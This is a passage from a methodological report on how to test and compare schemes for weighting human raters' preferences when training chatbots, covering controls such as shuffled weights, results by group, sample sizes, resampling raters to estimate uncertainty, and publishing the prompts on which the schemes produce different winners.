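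4. Have people who supplied no training data compare the models' answers without knowing which scheme produced them.
5. Report every group's result next to the averages.
6. Calculate the uncertainty by resampling raters.
7. Publish the questions on which the schemes disagree.

The test should compare the developer's preferred scheme with per-session and per-person weighting, so that the effect of each change can be measured separately. Shuffled weights are a useful control because they are as unequal as the real ones, and so make training about as noisy, but don't systematically favor any group. If the preferred scheme does no better than the shuffled weights, its gain didn't come from giving the right people more influence. For a panel, the equivalent control is a set of random panels of the same size.

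Before training any chatbots, the developer can check the reward models. In the three-country example, the model trained with per-session weights should score X above Y, and the model trained with per-capita weights should score X below Y. If the two models' scores match, the weights have had no effect and the developer should look for a mistake in the code.

Reporting by group matters because each scheme tends to look best by its own standard. In the same example, a model that always answers Y pleases about two thirds of all people, but only a minority in Middle and in Small. Y is better if people count equally, and X is better if countries do. Developers can't use an experiment to choose between these standards, because they have to choose one to score the experiment. The sortition experiment also scored models by one such standard, a set of principles from the US public, which suited the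 methods designed to match US adults. Principles from India might have produced a different ranking.

The judges should come from the target population, with enough people from each group to report results separately, because groups can rank the same model differently. When Petrova and colleagues compared 28 models, one from the French company Mistral ranked first among Americans under 35 and fifth among those aged 55 or over. In the UK, it dropped from second to tenth.

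The number of judgments needed depends on how small a difference the developer wants to detect. At the usual 95% confidence level, the developer needs about 4,900 independent judgments to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true win rate of 52% from a tie, but only about 140 for a win rate of 62%. Judgments from the same person are not fully independent, so the developer will need more if each judge makes several. The developer should also compare how long the models' answers are and how much they flatter the user, and check whether the winning model still wins when these are similar.

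Ordinary conversations may not reveal the differences that matter. In a study by Petrova and colleagues, people chose their own topics, and 65% of their verdicts on trust, ethics and safety were ties, compared with 10% of their verdicts on the overall winner. The topic can also change how models rank. In the original PRISM data, the open model Zephyr-7B did well in conversations about controversial subjects and poorly in unguided ones, while Claude 2 did the opposite. The test should therefore include both everyday prompts and prompts on which the raters disagreed, with separate results for each.

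To estimate the uncertainty, the developer draws a new set of raters at random from the original ones, allowing repeats, and recalculates the result. It does this about 1,000 times. Resampling individual comparisons instead would treat one person's repeated verdicts as separate opinions. In the example, resampling comparisons would give the per-session result a margin of error of about 0.9 points, while resampling raters within each country gives 3.2 points. Under per-country weights, where X leads with 53.3%, Y would win in about one resample in 40. Under per-capita weights, X would almost never win.

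Training 1,000 chatbots would cost too much, but the developer can fit a small reward model to each resample and train full chatbots on only a few. The developer should also resample the judges, since a different group could change the result.

The last step is to run all the models on the same prompts and list the prompts where the schemes produce different winners. For each one, the list should give the competing answers, the winner under each scheme, the support in each group and the number of raters behind each figure. An AI judge can help find candidates, but people should confirm them. The developer should rewrite prompts that could identify a user, and mark winners that often change when it resamples the raters.

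A list of the prompts on which the weighting schemes disagree lets outsiders see what the choice of weights affects. If the schemes disagree on 40 of 3,000 prompts, and most of those concern religion or the language of a small country, the developer can consult the people affected. It can also check whether any of the 40 have a factual answer that no weighting should override.
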